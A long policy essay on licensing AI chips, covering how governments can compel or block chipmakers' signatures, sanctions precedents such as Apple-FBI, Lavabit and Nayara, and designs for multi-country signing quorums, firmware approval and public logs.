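The government already applies these laws to software licenses. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay about $3.3 million over sales to customers in Russia, Crimea and other restricted places, and part of the case concerned activating software for them. According to BIS, employees of Microsoft Russia ordered licenses for a blacklisted organization in the names of parties that were not on the list.

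If the United States sanctioned the owner of a Brazilian data center full of Nvidia chips today, the owner would lose technical support and future deliveries, but the chips would keep running. If the chips needed a new license from Nvidia every six days, the whole data center would stop within a week if Nvidia simply issued no more licenses.

### Orders to sign

Making a company sign is harder than stopping it from signing, because the government has to command an action. This would matter during a soft pause if, for example, the Pentagon wanted its own data centers to keep running.

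One tool the U.S. government could use is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept defense orders and fill them ahead of everyone else's. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may generally reject an order for a service it doesn't perform. Nvidia could argue this if the Pentagon ordered firmware without a license check, but not if the Pentagon wanted a few more operating licenses and Nvidia already signed thousands a day.

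The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026, when the company would not drop its contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California blocked the label while the case went on. The dispute shows that officials are willing to consider using the act for this purpose, but it doesn't show whether a court would let them.

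The other tool is a court order requiring a company to help. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders that help them carry out their other decisions, such as search warrants. In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much work the order would require, and whether the FBI could manage without the company's help.

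### Apple and the FBI

In 2016 the FBI tried to use the All Writs Act to make Apple sign software. The FBI had the locked work iPhone of one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone imposed growing delays between passcode guesses and might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

On February 16, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI load software that would remove both protections on that one phone and let a computer enter passcode guesses. Even if the FBI had written the software itself, the phone would have rejected it without Apple's signature. Nvidia GPUs also reject unsigned firmware.

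Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never given courts this power and that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It also argued that computer code is speech, so the government could not make the company write and sign code it objected to. Prosecutors suggested in a footnote to their reply that Apple could avoid the work by handing over its source code and signing key.

James Orenstein, a judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request about another iPhone on February 29. The day before the San Bernardino hearing, the government asked to postpone it because someone outside Apple had found a way into the phone. A week later the FBI had the data, and Pym withdrew the order at the government's request. As a result, no appeals court considered whether a company must sign software against its will.

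A company that issued operating licenses would have a weaker case than Apple did. It would be closely connected to the matter because the chips would need its licenses to run, and nobody else could produce its signature. Signing one more license would take a fraction of a second, so the company could hardly call the work a burden. Its best defense might be that the All Writs Act only supports other legal proceedings. Prosecutors couldn't use the Act just because they wanted a data center switched on, but a court that had ordered the seizure of smuggled chips might order the issuer to let the chips' licenses lapse.

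The government has also made a company surrender a private key. In 2013 the FBI was investigating a customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service that Edward Snowden used. The FBI obtained a warrant for the key that protected traffic to the site. That key would have exposed all of Lavabit's roughly 400,000 users. The owner, Ladar Levison, first delivered it as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy, which he did two days later. He then closed the service. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his main objections in time.

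Keeping an authorization key in a sealed signing device would not protect a license issuer from such orders, because a court could order the company to use the device. Nor could the issuer shut down in protest, as Levison finally did, because closing its signing service would stop every customer's chips.

### What Chinese law asks of Huawei

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep what they learn about it secret. It also lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Cybersecurity Law, which also took effect in June 2017, requires network operators to give technical support to police and state security agencies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes.

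A 2021 regulation also requires a company that learns of a security flaw in its network products to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. If Huawei discovered a way around the license check on its Ascend chips, officials might learn of it before Huawei had time to fix it.

Huawei says that these laws don't oblige it to put back doors in its products, and that it would refuse if asked. It has published an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun that supports this reading. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that the opinion deals mainly with the text of the statutes, but that a Chinese company has no realistic way to resist a demand the Communist Party considers important. Clarke's argument is more persuasive, because a legal limit on officials does little to protect a company if no independent court will enforce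 it.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has ever forced Huawei to sign firmware. But the secrecy duty would make such evidence hard to find, and Huawei might agree without being forced. American companies can also receive surveillance orders that they are forbidden to disclose. The difference is that Apple could publish a letter opposing the FBI's request, fight it in court for six weeks and keep selling phones.

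### Shares in chipmakers and a cut of their sales

Governments also own parts of chip companies. Taiwan's National Development Fund owns about 6% of TSMC, and a Chinese state fund has invested in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips. The United States took a stake of about 10% in Intel in August 2025.

The Intel deal shows how a government can get what it wants without a formal order. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes documents from a shareholder lawsuit, obtained by WIRED. Under the deal, the government would release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won and receive Intel shares in return. David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." A summary for the directors says Shapiro accepted that they could refuse, but said refusing would have consequences he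 couldn't predict.

Earlier that month President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. The directors' minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, yet the board approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A hearing in the case is scheduled for December 10, 2026.

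*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the government still held 433.3 million Intel shares, worth about $24 billion, in early November 2026. *政府零成本获英特尔近10%股权 董事会压力下妥协* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that the government has promised to vote them as Intel's board recommends. The shares therefore give officials little formal say over a signing key. Officials had more power over Intel before they owned shares, because they controlled money the company needed.

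In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, including Nvidia's H20. When Nvidia reported its results later that month, the government had not yet published a rule for collecting the money. Lawyers doubted the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export control law forbids fees for license applications.

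The later deal for the more powerful H200 used an import tariff instead. Nvidia sent the chips from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government could collect 25% (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026 (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If the tariff applied to the full price, the government collected about $600 million.

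That income has stopped for now. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping the chips and had no current plans to resume.

The government can influence Nvidia without shares or payments. In November 2026 Trump called in to a board meeting to argue for Huang's return as chief executive, according to a Semafor report cited in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026). A White House spokesman confirmed that the president was "totally involved." The directors would presumably also take a call about a customer's licenses.

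### Khan's email account

Cloud services have already had disputes of this kind. On February 6, 2025, Trump ordered sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, was the first person named. In May the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

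Microsoft (2025) denied to Danish media on May 28 that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. It said it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that "resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official," which leaves open who disconnected Khan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, declined to describe the exact circumstances, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*.

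Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward was more definite in February 2026, when he told British members of parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to terminate the account, according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologized to the committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked for a correction, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. The company went back to saying that it had been in contact with the court throughout.

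The account was disabled because of the sanctions, whoever disabled it. Any American company that kept serving Khan risked penalties, so the order did not need to mention email. Microsoft reportedly now hopes to avoid the problem by treating itself as only a technical platform and letting customers decide which of their employees have access. A license issuer could not do the same, because only the issuer could renew a sanctioned data center's license.

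### Nayara Energy

Microsoft has suspended services to a customer after sanctions from a government other than its own. The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on July 18, 2025. Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara within days, and employees lost access to Outlook and Teams. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that Nayara used the Indian provider Rediff for email during the suspension.

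Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the European rules, according to S&P Global, and asked the Delhi High Court to restore the services. The court issued a notice to Microsoft on July 28. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Microsoft restored the services within days and Nayara withdrew its case.

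So Microsoft made the decision, and reversed it soon after Nayara went to court. Microsoft said it was discussing the matter with the European Union. Nayara owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, which gave it the money and importance to get a hearing quickly. A small neocloud whose chips had stopped might wait much longer for one.

The case also shows that a company must consider the laws of every place where it does a lot of business. One government might therefore forbid Nvidia to license a data center while another punishes it for refusing. China prepared for such conflicts in 2021 with a law that lets Chinese companies sue firms that carry out foreign sanctions against them.

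Companies sometimes refuse service on their own, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military unit. But in the most recent dispute, over satellite links for Ukrainian drones, even the people affected can't tell whether a government was involved.

### Starshield in Ukraine

Starshield is the military version of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine uses it to guide attack drones and the interceptors that ram Russia's jet-powered drones. In October 2026 Ukrainian forces reported that the connection failed on anything moving faster than about 160 kilometers an hour. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook 2026) reports that some of their most-used drones could then fly only half as fast as before.

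Accounts conflict over who ordered the October limit. According to *White House Decision Limited Starshield Access for Ukraine, Sources Say* (Davis, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, a senior Ukrainian official said Kyiv had been told that the order came from the White House, while a senior US official said Trump had not requested the limit. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order. Musk said he had restricted only Starlink, and accused Ukraine of violating its terms of service by using it for lethal attacks. He said limits on Starshield were up to the US government.

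The service returned to normal, but on November 12 President Volodymyr Zelensky said the limit was back along the whole front line and in occupied territory. US negotiators were meeting Vladimir Putin at the time. SpaceX said the claim was false and that nothing had changed (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). The next day Zelensky said SpaceX had blamed a technical issue, and that he did not believe that explanation.

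Senior Ukrainian officials thought the limit was meant to pressure them in the peace talks, according to *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026). They have not proved this, and the Pentagon had not explained what was happening. *Who capped Ukraine's Starshield?* (Vivdych, 2026) reported on December 2 that NATO couldn't tell who was responsible either.

A steady cutoff at 100 miles an hour looks more like a setting than a fault, but we can't tell from it who chose the setting. A license issuer could create the same confusion by letting a few licenses lapse and blaming its servers. To prevent this, the rules could require the issuer to publish a signed reason for every refusal. Buterin's suggestion that signers publish their signatures on a blockchain would also help, because everyone could see which signature was missing.

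### Nvidia and the H20 summons

A government can also seriously damage a chipmaker by making the company's customers suspicious, even if it never uses its power over the company. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling the H20 in China, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the risks of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip.

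In a statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator pointed to US lawmakers who wanted tracking features in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts considered Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely already mature. The regulator did not claim to have found a back door, but it used work on chip governance as evidence against chips that contained none of the proposed mechanisms.

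Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them," according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. A few days later, Nvidia published a statement against building kill switches into chips, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them.

A summons is not a penalty in China, and the fines that might have followed were small, at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for the company. A formal security review would have been much worse. In 2023 the American memory chipmaker Micron failed one that took less than two months, and operators of critical infrastructure in China had to stop buying its products. Private companies became wary of Micron too.

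Nvidia's H20 business never recovered. In August 2025 the company told investors that it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips in the following quarter if political obstacles cleared, but it sold about $50 million worth. Chinese officials had been urging companies not to buy the chips, according to press reports.

It is impossible to say how much of this was due to fear of a back door. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and Geopolitechs notes that doubts about the H20 grew after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly described it as outdated. The security allegation may have been partly a convenient reason for a policy China already favored. But the allegation would be far more convincing if Nvidia's chips needed a regular signature from a company under American law, because Nvidia could no longer answer that nobody could control them remotely.

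### Going to court, or having no key

Companies often reply that they would fight improper orders. Milward told the British committee that Microsoft was willing to defend its government customers in US courts "all the way to the extreme end." He added that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long. Charlie Maynard, a committee member, was not reassured, because the US government can hurt Microsoft more than any customer can.

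Lawsuits sometimes work, as Anthropic's early success shows, but chip licenses could expire before a court rules. Apple's dispute with the FBI lasted 42 days, from the first order to its withdrawal. A chip owner with six-day licenses would need seven renewals in that time. Apple could leave the phone locked while it argued, but a license issuer that obeyed a ban while challenging it would shut down its customer's chips. Longer licenses would give judges more time, but would also let smuggled chips run for longer.

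The courts may also give a foreign customer little help. US judges usually defer to the president on sanctions and export controls, and a foreign company with no presence in the country has few constitutional rights there. The license issuer might have better legal grounds to sue, but it would have to spend its own money and use up political goodwill to protect the customer's data center.

A more dependable defense is to have nothing useful to hand over. In 2016 a grand jury in Virginia demanded data about two users of the encrypted messaging app Signal. The organization behind the app could supply only the date one account was created and the date it last connected, because it kept almost nothing else. Similarly, a chipmaker that held no authorization key could respond to a demand for operating licenses by saying it can't produce them.

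That answer would be true but incomplete if the chipmaker still held the firmware signing key, because its home state could order it to sign firmware that skipped the license check. The defense would work only if the check were built into the silicon, as in Petrie's security blocks, or if the chip required a second firmware signature from a body outside the country, as a modified version of Caliptra might.

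Governments can still object to such a design. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups for which only the users held keys. Apple withdrew the option from British customers instead of weakening the encryption. A chipmaker's home state could likewise demand its own key in the next generation of chips. Such an order couldn't change chips already sold, so it would take years to have much effect.

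### Would Nvidia and Huawei check each other?

Chipmakers in different countries would mostly serve their own states. Nvidia and Huawei each sign only for their own chips, so neither could check the other directly unless every chip needed both signatures. The United States would be very unlikely to accept this, because Beijing could then shut down American data centers by ordering Huawei not to sign. Adding Google, AMD and Amazon as signers would not bring in another government, since all three are American.

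With separate keys, the only restraint on either government would be the threat of retaliation. If Washington ended a soft pause by having Nvidia sign new firmware, Beijing could have Huawei do the same. But the threat would be one-sided, because the four American designers that Epoch AI tracks shipped about 33 times as much computing power as Huawei in the last quarter of 2025. Many AI chips in China also come from Nvidia, so the United States could restart its own data centers while withholding the signatures those chips need. China would therefore have strong reasons to reject the scheme or to bypass the signature check on the Nvidia chips it already has.

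Governments check each other when a sale needs approval from both. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports, and around 600,000 of the chips were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026. Either government could block the trade. Requiring both approvals would protect against reckless ones, but customers would have to fear two governments instead of one.

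A single chipmaker can also be caught between two states. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, with a Chinese owner and a large packaging plant in China. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 emergency law, giving itself the power to block the company's decisions. China responded within days by banning exports from the plant. Each government now controlled part of the company, and carmakers in several countries, which had no say in the dispute, began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

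## Should companies be excluded, included or limited to operating the system?

Companies should build and run the licensing system without holding the keys that sign licenses. Excluding them isn't realistic, because they design the chips and maintain the firmware. But giving them some of the keys would also give their home governments power over licensing. Limiting them to running the system works only if chips reject firmware signed only by the chipmaker. Nvidia says nobody should hold such keys.

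### Nvidia's case against any keys

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., set out the company's objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, soon after Chinese regulators had summoned the company over the H20 and while Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. Reber therefore had reason to reassure Chinese customers and persuade US lawmakers, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

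Reber argues that good security uses several layers of defense so that no single flaw can bring a system down. A kill switch deliberately creates such a flaw, and hackers or hostile governments would look for it. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners and air traffic radar as well as AI data centers, so the damage could spread widely.

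His historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government planned to split a copy between the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury Department. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Every call began with a block of data that let them recover the key for that call. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one, after about 65,000 attempts on average, and then hold a conversation the police couldn't decrypt. Few buyers outside the government wanted the chip, and the government soon abandoned the plan.

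Someone who obtained both halves of the Clipper keys could have listened to private calls, whereas the authorization key in the main version of Petrie's security blocks reveals nothing about the customer's data. The chip stores only a public key. A thief with the authorization key could license chips that ought to stop, but couldn't stop chips that the rightful signers were still licensing. The license check would also be public knowledge, so Reber's objection to secret back doors doesn't apply, although owners might not have consented to it.

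Other parts of the comparison with Clipper are stronger. Blaze's discovery let users escape government control. A flaw in a license check would do the same, and a flaw in the silicon would be permanent. Buyers avoided Clipper without proof of abuse, and foreign buyers might avoid licensed AI chips without it too. A licensing system also has its own points of failure, such as the loss of every authorization key.

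Aarne and Petrie discuss letting chips with expired firmware still do small-scale computing, which would limit the harm from such a failure. A similar rule could apply to expired licenses. But they expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions. Limiting licenses to data center chips would exempt medical scanners, but not hospital software that runs on a cloud provider's GPUs.

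Reber's argument is therefore strong against a hidden switch under one party's control, and weaker against a public check with several signers.

### Verifying without a lock

A better argument for having no authorization keys is that governments might get what they need by checking how chips are used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second device, called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the chip and sign statements about them, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. It could also enforce rules, but a version that only verified claims would give governments no new means of coercion.

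Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification might also be more stable than one based on locks. In their model, two rival states each value cooperation at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0, and an uncontrolled race causes a catastrophe with probability *d*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that breaks the agreement first wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement first is therefore worth *W*(1 − *d*)*p* on average, and both states do better by keeping it as long as this is less than 1.

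With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a state does better by keeping the agreement only if *p*, its chance of winning after breaking it, stays below 74%. Verification keeps *p* close to 50%, because the other state can respond as soon as it detects cheating. Locks could raise *p* if one state found a way around them while its rival's chips stayed under control. That state might have a 90% chance of winning, which would make breaking the agreement worth about 1.2, compared with 1 for keeping it. A state whose chipmaker can sign an override already has a way around the lock.

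The result depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, *p* would have to stay below 56%, which even good verification might not achieve.

Verification also can't disable a smuggled chip or keep a data center idle during a soft pause. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state could cheat by claiming it had lost some of its chips, and that denying those chips licenses would help restore confidence. A verification agreement would leave every chip ready for use the moment the agreement collapsed. If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours, its rival would discover the cheating too late. Aarne and Petrie didn't find such a fast advantage plausible in April 2025, but AI has advanced a lot since then.

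Two governments that can retaliate against each other might manage without authorization keys. A government trying to stop smugglers has much more use for them, because smugglers already expect punishment if caught.

### Leaving the decision to the chipmaker

Letting the chipmaker decide alone would be the fastest arrangement to set up, because it could start before anyone negotiated a treaty. Nvidia knows its chips, has records of its customers and could repair a faulty license check without asking six governments. Nvidia also tightened its export safeguards on November 30, 2026, before the law required it. But CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the announcement came just before its chief executive had to answer questions in Congress, so it is better evidence that political pressure works than that companies restrain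 themselves.

The government's record doesn't show that it should hold the keys instead of companies. At the Senate hearing on December 3, Senator Elizabeth Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put profits ahead of national security and "why our government let him do that," according to Hendrix's transcript.

Still, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the same hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia probably knows more about its customers than any other chipmaker, and the smuggling happened anyway. If Nvidia alone issued licenses, it would have to switch off machines it had profited from selling, and no other signer could overrule it when it made a mistake or gave in to its home government.

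Sole control is much easier to defend when companies use it only on their own chips. Petrie and colleagues would let different parties set the rules, from the owner of a single chip to a quorum of states. For instance, a cloud provider could require its own signature on its GPUs, which would make them useless to a thief. Nobody else would need a say, because the provider would be restricting only itself.

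### Giving companies some of the keys

Some companies may be too important to leave out. Aarne and Petrie expect states to approve most decisions, but note that a major multinational might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. Companies could also make useful signers because they would spot technical problems that diplomats might miss, and would lose customers if licensing stopped for no good reason. A panel of three governments and three companies might look more balanced than one of six governments.

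The trouble is that a quorum protects against mistakes and abuse only if its members don't all go wrong together. Suppose any four of six signers can issue a license, and each has an independent 10% chance of approving one that it should refuse. The chance that at least four do so is

15 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9 + 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.13%.

There are 15 ways to choose four signers out of six, and 6 ways to choose five.

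Now suppose three of the signers are American companies, and there is a 10% chance that the US government compels all three to approve a license wrongly. Otherwise they sign correctly. If the government does compel them, it needs only one more signature, and the chance that at least one of the other three signers makes a mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The overall chance of a wrongful approval is 10% of 27%, or about 2.7%, which is 21 times as high as before.

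The same three companies could also halt all licensing by refusing to sign, because only three signers would remain and a license needs four. In general, if *k* of *n* signers must agree, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them to block a license. Aarne and Petrie give *n* − *k*, which is one too few. The table uses the same 10% for wrongful refusals.

| Signers that one government can compel together | Chance of a wrongful approval | Chance of a wrongful block |
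|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| Two companies | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Three companies | 2.7% | 10% |
| Three companies, plus the government's own key | 10% | 10% |

The last row is the most realistic if the companies are American, since the United States would surely insist on holding its own key. With its own signature and those of three companies, it could license any chip without another country's approval. Clipper had a similar weakness, because the two agencies that held the halves of each key were both part of the executive branch.

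Nobody has the data to estimate the 10%, so the table is useful only for comparing rows. The first row is also optimistic, because allied governments share intelligence and could all believe the same false report about a customer.

A panel could reduce the problem by giving all the companies under one government one joint vote. Aarne and Petrie suggest that small states could similarly act together as one approver. Raising the quorum to five of six would also cut the chance of a wrongful approval with three linked companies from 2.7% to about 0.3%, but any two signers could then block a license.

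Aarne and Petrie also mention the opposite arrangement, in which a license from any one of several major states is enough. This protects owners well, since a chip would stop only if every signer refused. With six independent signers, the chance of a wrongful block would be one in a million, but the chance of a wrongful approval would be 47%.

Giving chipmakers a key carries a further danger, because a chipmaker that signs its own firmware already has a way around the controls on its chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that a signer might find such a workaround and then refuse to sign for anyone else's chips. If Google held an authorization key, it could join two other signers in blocking all licenses while releasing firmware that kept its own TPUs running. Companies can advise the signers and publish objections to their decisions without holding a key.

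### Six countries with a company as operator

Foster's proposal that any four of six countries could issue a license comes closest to limiting companies to operating the system. Its main attraction is that the signers would not be selling the chips. Foster also sees licenses as a way to make governments negotiate. In his example of six-month licenses, owners would have to renew twice a year, and if Elon Musk stopped reporting how he used his chips, the signers could raise it at the next renewal. Foster thinks AI safety conferences would then begin to matter, because countries would be deciding the conditions for running a GPU.

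Foster argues that other democracies would not accept a US president deciding alone. Scientists he knows who have worked in Europe, Asia and the United States mistrust the American government more than he would once have believed.

Foster describes both splitting one key and reassembling it, and giving every country its own key. The difference matters when a company runs the service. If four countries sent their parts of a key to Nvidia's server for reassembly, Nvidia could copy the complete key and would no longer need the countries. Separate keys avoid this risk because they don't have to be reassembled.

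Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking separate signatures on a firmware update. The chip computes a fingerprint of the file and goes through the signatures one at a time. It ignores signatures from unlisted signers and repeat signatures from the same signer, checks the rest against the signers' public keys, and accepts the file once it has counted enough valid ones. The same steps would work for a license.

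Each country could then keep its key in a signing device on its own territory, while the company collected requests from chips and delivered the licenses. The company couldn't forge a license, but it could withhold a customer's requests and claim they were lost. Petrie and Aarne point out that licenses can travel by any channel, so chip owners could also apply to the countries directly. For data centers that must stay isolated, they suggest data diodes, which let a license in but no data out.

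In Foster's example, the chip checks its license only when it starts. It would also need to check while it is working, as in Petrie's designs.

One internet service already divides the work this way. The American company Verisign maintains the root zone, the master list that directs computers to domains such as .com and .org, and signs it with a working key. ICANN, a nonprofit, holds the master key used to certify Verisign's key. About four times a year, ICANN holds a public ceremony to approve the working keys for the coming months. No one can use the master key unless at least three of seven outside volunteers attend.

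In February 2020 a stuck safe delayed the DNS root zone's key-signing ceremony by four days, but this caused no disruption because the existing signatures were valid for weeks longer. A licensing service would need a similar margin. However, the root zone is a poor model for keeping control away from one government, because Verisign and ICANN are both American and the ceremonies take place in the United States.

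### How Intel stopped approving enclaves

Intel once had the power to authorize programs on its processors and gave most of it up. In 2015 it introduced SGX, which creates protected areas of memory, called enclaves, that even the operating system can't read. An enclave needed a token from a program called a launch enclave before it could start, and the processor accepted only launch enclaves signed by Intel. *Malware in the SGX supply chain* (2019) explains that developers could test their enclaves freely in debug mode but needed a production license from Intel to release them. *SGXIO* (2017) describes the launch enclave as a controversial feature that gave Intel full control over which enclaves could run.

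Intel later added Flexible Launch Control, which lets a machine's owner choose the launch enclave by changing the stored fingerprint of the key that must sign it. The default launch enclave now allows any enclave to run in production, according to *SinClave* (2023). An AI chip could store the fingerprints of six countries' keys in a similar place, but its owner must not be able to change them.

Intel's example shows that a chipmaker can hand over authorization and keep selling the chip. But Intel handed it to its own customers, who had good reason to want it. AI chipmakers would be handing it to governments that might refuse to authorize their customers, which is much less attractive commercially.

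Intel also kept control of the deeper layers of the system. *TALUS* (2023) explains that SGX's security depends on the processor and its microcode, the low-level code that controls how the processor runs instructions. Intel signs that code, so it could presumably still change how its processors decide which enclaves may start. Intel also supplies the enclave that proves to outsiders that other enclaves are genuine. An AI chipmaker that gave up only the authorization key would keep the same kind of power.

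### Requiring several signatures on firmware

A chipmaker that signs firmware alone can override any quorum, so chips should accept new firmware only if at least four of the six countries have also signed it. Someone who stole the chipmaker's signing key would then need keys from four countries as well. *Automotive HSMs* (2026) warns that in cars, which accept firmware signed with the manufacturer's key alone, a thief with that key could spread malicious firmware to a whole fleet.

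Petrie and Aarne suggest that different changes could need different levels of approval. Adjusting one number within an agreed range might take a small majority, while replacing the whole system might take a larger one. The strictest rule should apply to updates that change the list of signers, because otherwise any four countries could remove the other two with the chipmaker's help.

Joint signing would still leave the chipmaker with a veto, since it could refuse to sign a necessary repair. To prevent this, the chip could accept either the signatures of the chipmaker and four of the six countries, or the signatures of all six countries. The countries could then approve a repair that the company refused to sign, but they would need its source code to write the repair.

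### A public log of every version

Signatures can prove that someone approved a version of the firmware, but not that they approved no others. Petrie and Aarne think that proving the absence of a signature would probably take evidence from every device that holds the private key. A public log avoids most of this problem. If chips load only firmware that appears in the log, they won't run a version that a company and its allies have signed in secret.

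Web browsers already use this idea. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch company DigiNotar and issued false certificates that could be used to impersonate Google's websites. Google engineers then developed public logs of certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack signed statements from such logs.

These logs combine the fingerprints of their entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until a single fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes only about 20 fingerprints, which a chip could check easily. A dishonest operator could show one log to the chips and another to the auditors, so several independent organizations should sign the final fingerprint.

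Auditors can learn from a log that a firmware version exists, but not whether it is safe. They would still need the source code and a way to confirm that it produces exactly the firmware in the log.

The countries also need watching. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that agrees to stricter firmware and then secretly signs an extension of the old version for its own data centers. They suggest keeping each signer's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting versions. The details still need research.

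### Open designs and independent tests

Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor to be fully open source and open to audit. Aarne and Petrie argue against relying on existing commercial designs because chip companies cut corners on security testing in their hurry to release products, and buyers usually can't judge the result. Open projects such as Caliptra are a better starting point, but they typically have limited resources.

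States that still distrusted each other could put two security processors in each device. Each bloc would build one of them to a common specification, and the device would lock if their outputs disagreed, so neither bloc could use a back door in its own processor undetected. Aarne and Petrie think doubling the security overhead, for example from 5% to 10%, would be tolerable. But both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, and a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

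Outside auditors would also have to watch the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that someone other than the manufacturer test every guarantee processor, and that inspectors send chips to testing sites at random. Customers would receive a random mix of devices, so that nobody could steer a tampered batch to a particular buyer. Representatives of each major bloc would stay on site, and some machines might be unable to make a different design without an international official's approval. Much of this would happen in factories that Nvidia doesn't own, so the signers would also need the cooperation of manufacturers such as TSMC.

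### Replacing the operator

The operator might go bankrupt, or its home government might forbid it from serving some of the countries in the scheme. The signers would therefore need up-to-date copies of the source code, the tools that turn it into firmware, and the records linking chips to their identity keys. They would also need a second organization, preferably in another country, that had already practiced running the service.

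The time available for a handover depends on how long the licenses last. With weekly licenses, a replacement would have only days before chips began to stop working. Six-month licenses would allow an orderly transfer but would also let smuggled chips run longer.

Delivering licenses would be easy for a successor compared with maintaining the firmware of a chip it didn't design, especially if the original engineers had left. The first operator's contract would have to require documentation good enough for others to take over, and the signers would have to test that documentation while the operator was still willing to help.

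### Slower repairs and reluctant companies

Joint signing would slow security fixes. Suppose each of six countries has an independent 80% chance of finishing its review of a fix within a week. The chance that at least four finish in time is about 90%, but the chance that all six do is only 26%. Aarne and Petrie's basic design requires every approver to sign a new update, which protects better against abuse but causes this delay. They warn that adding more approvers makes decisions slower.

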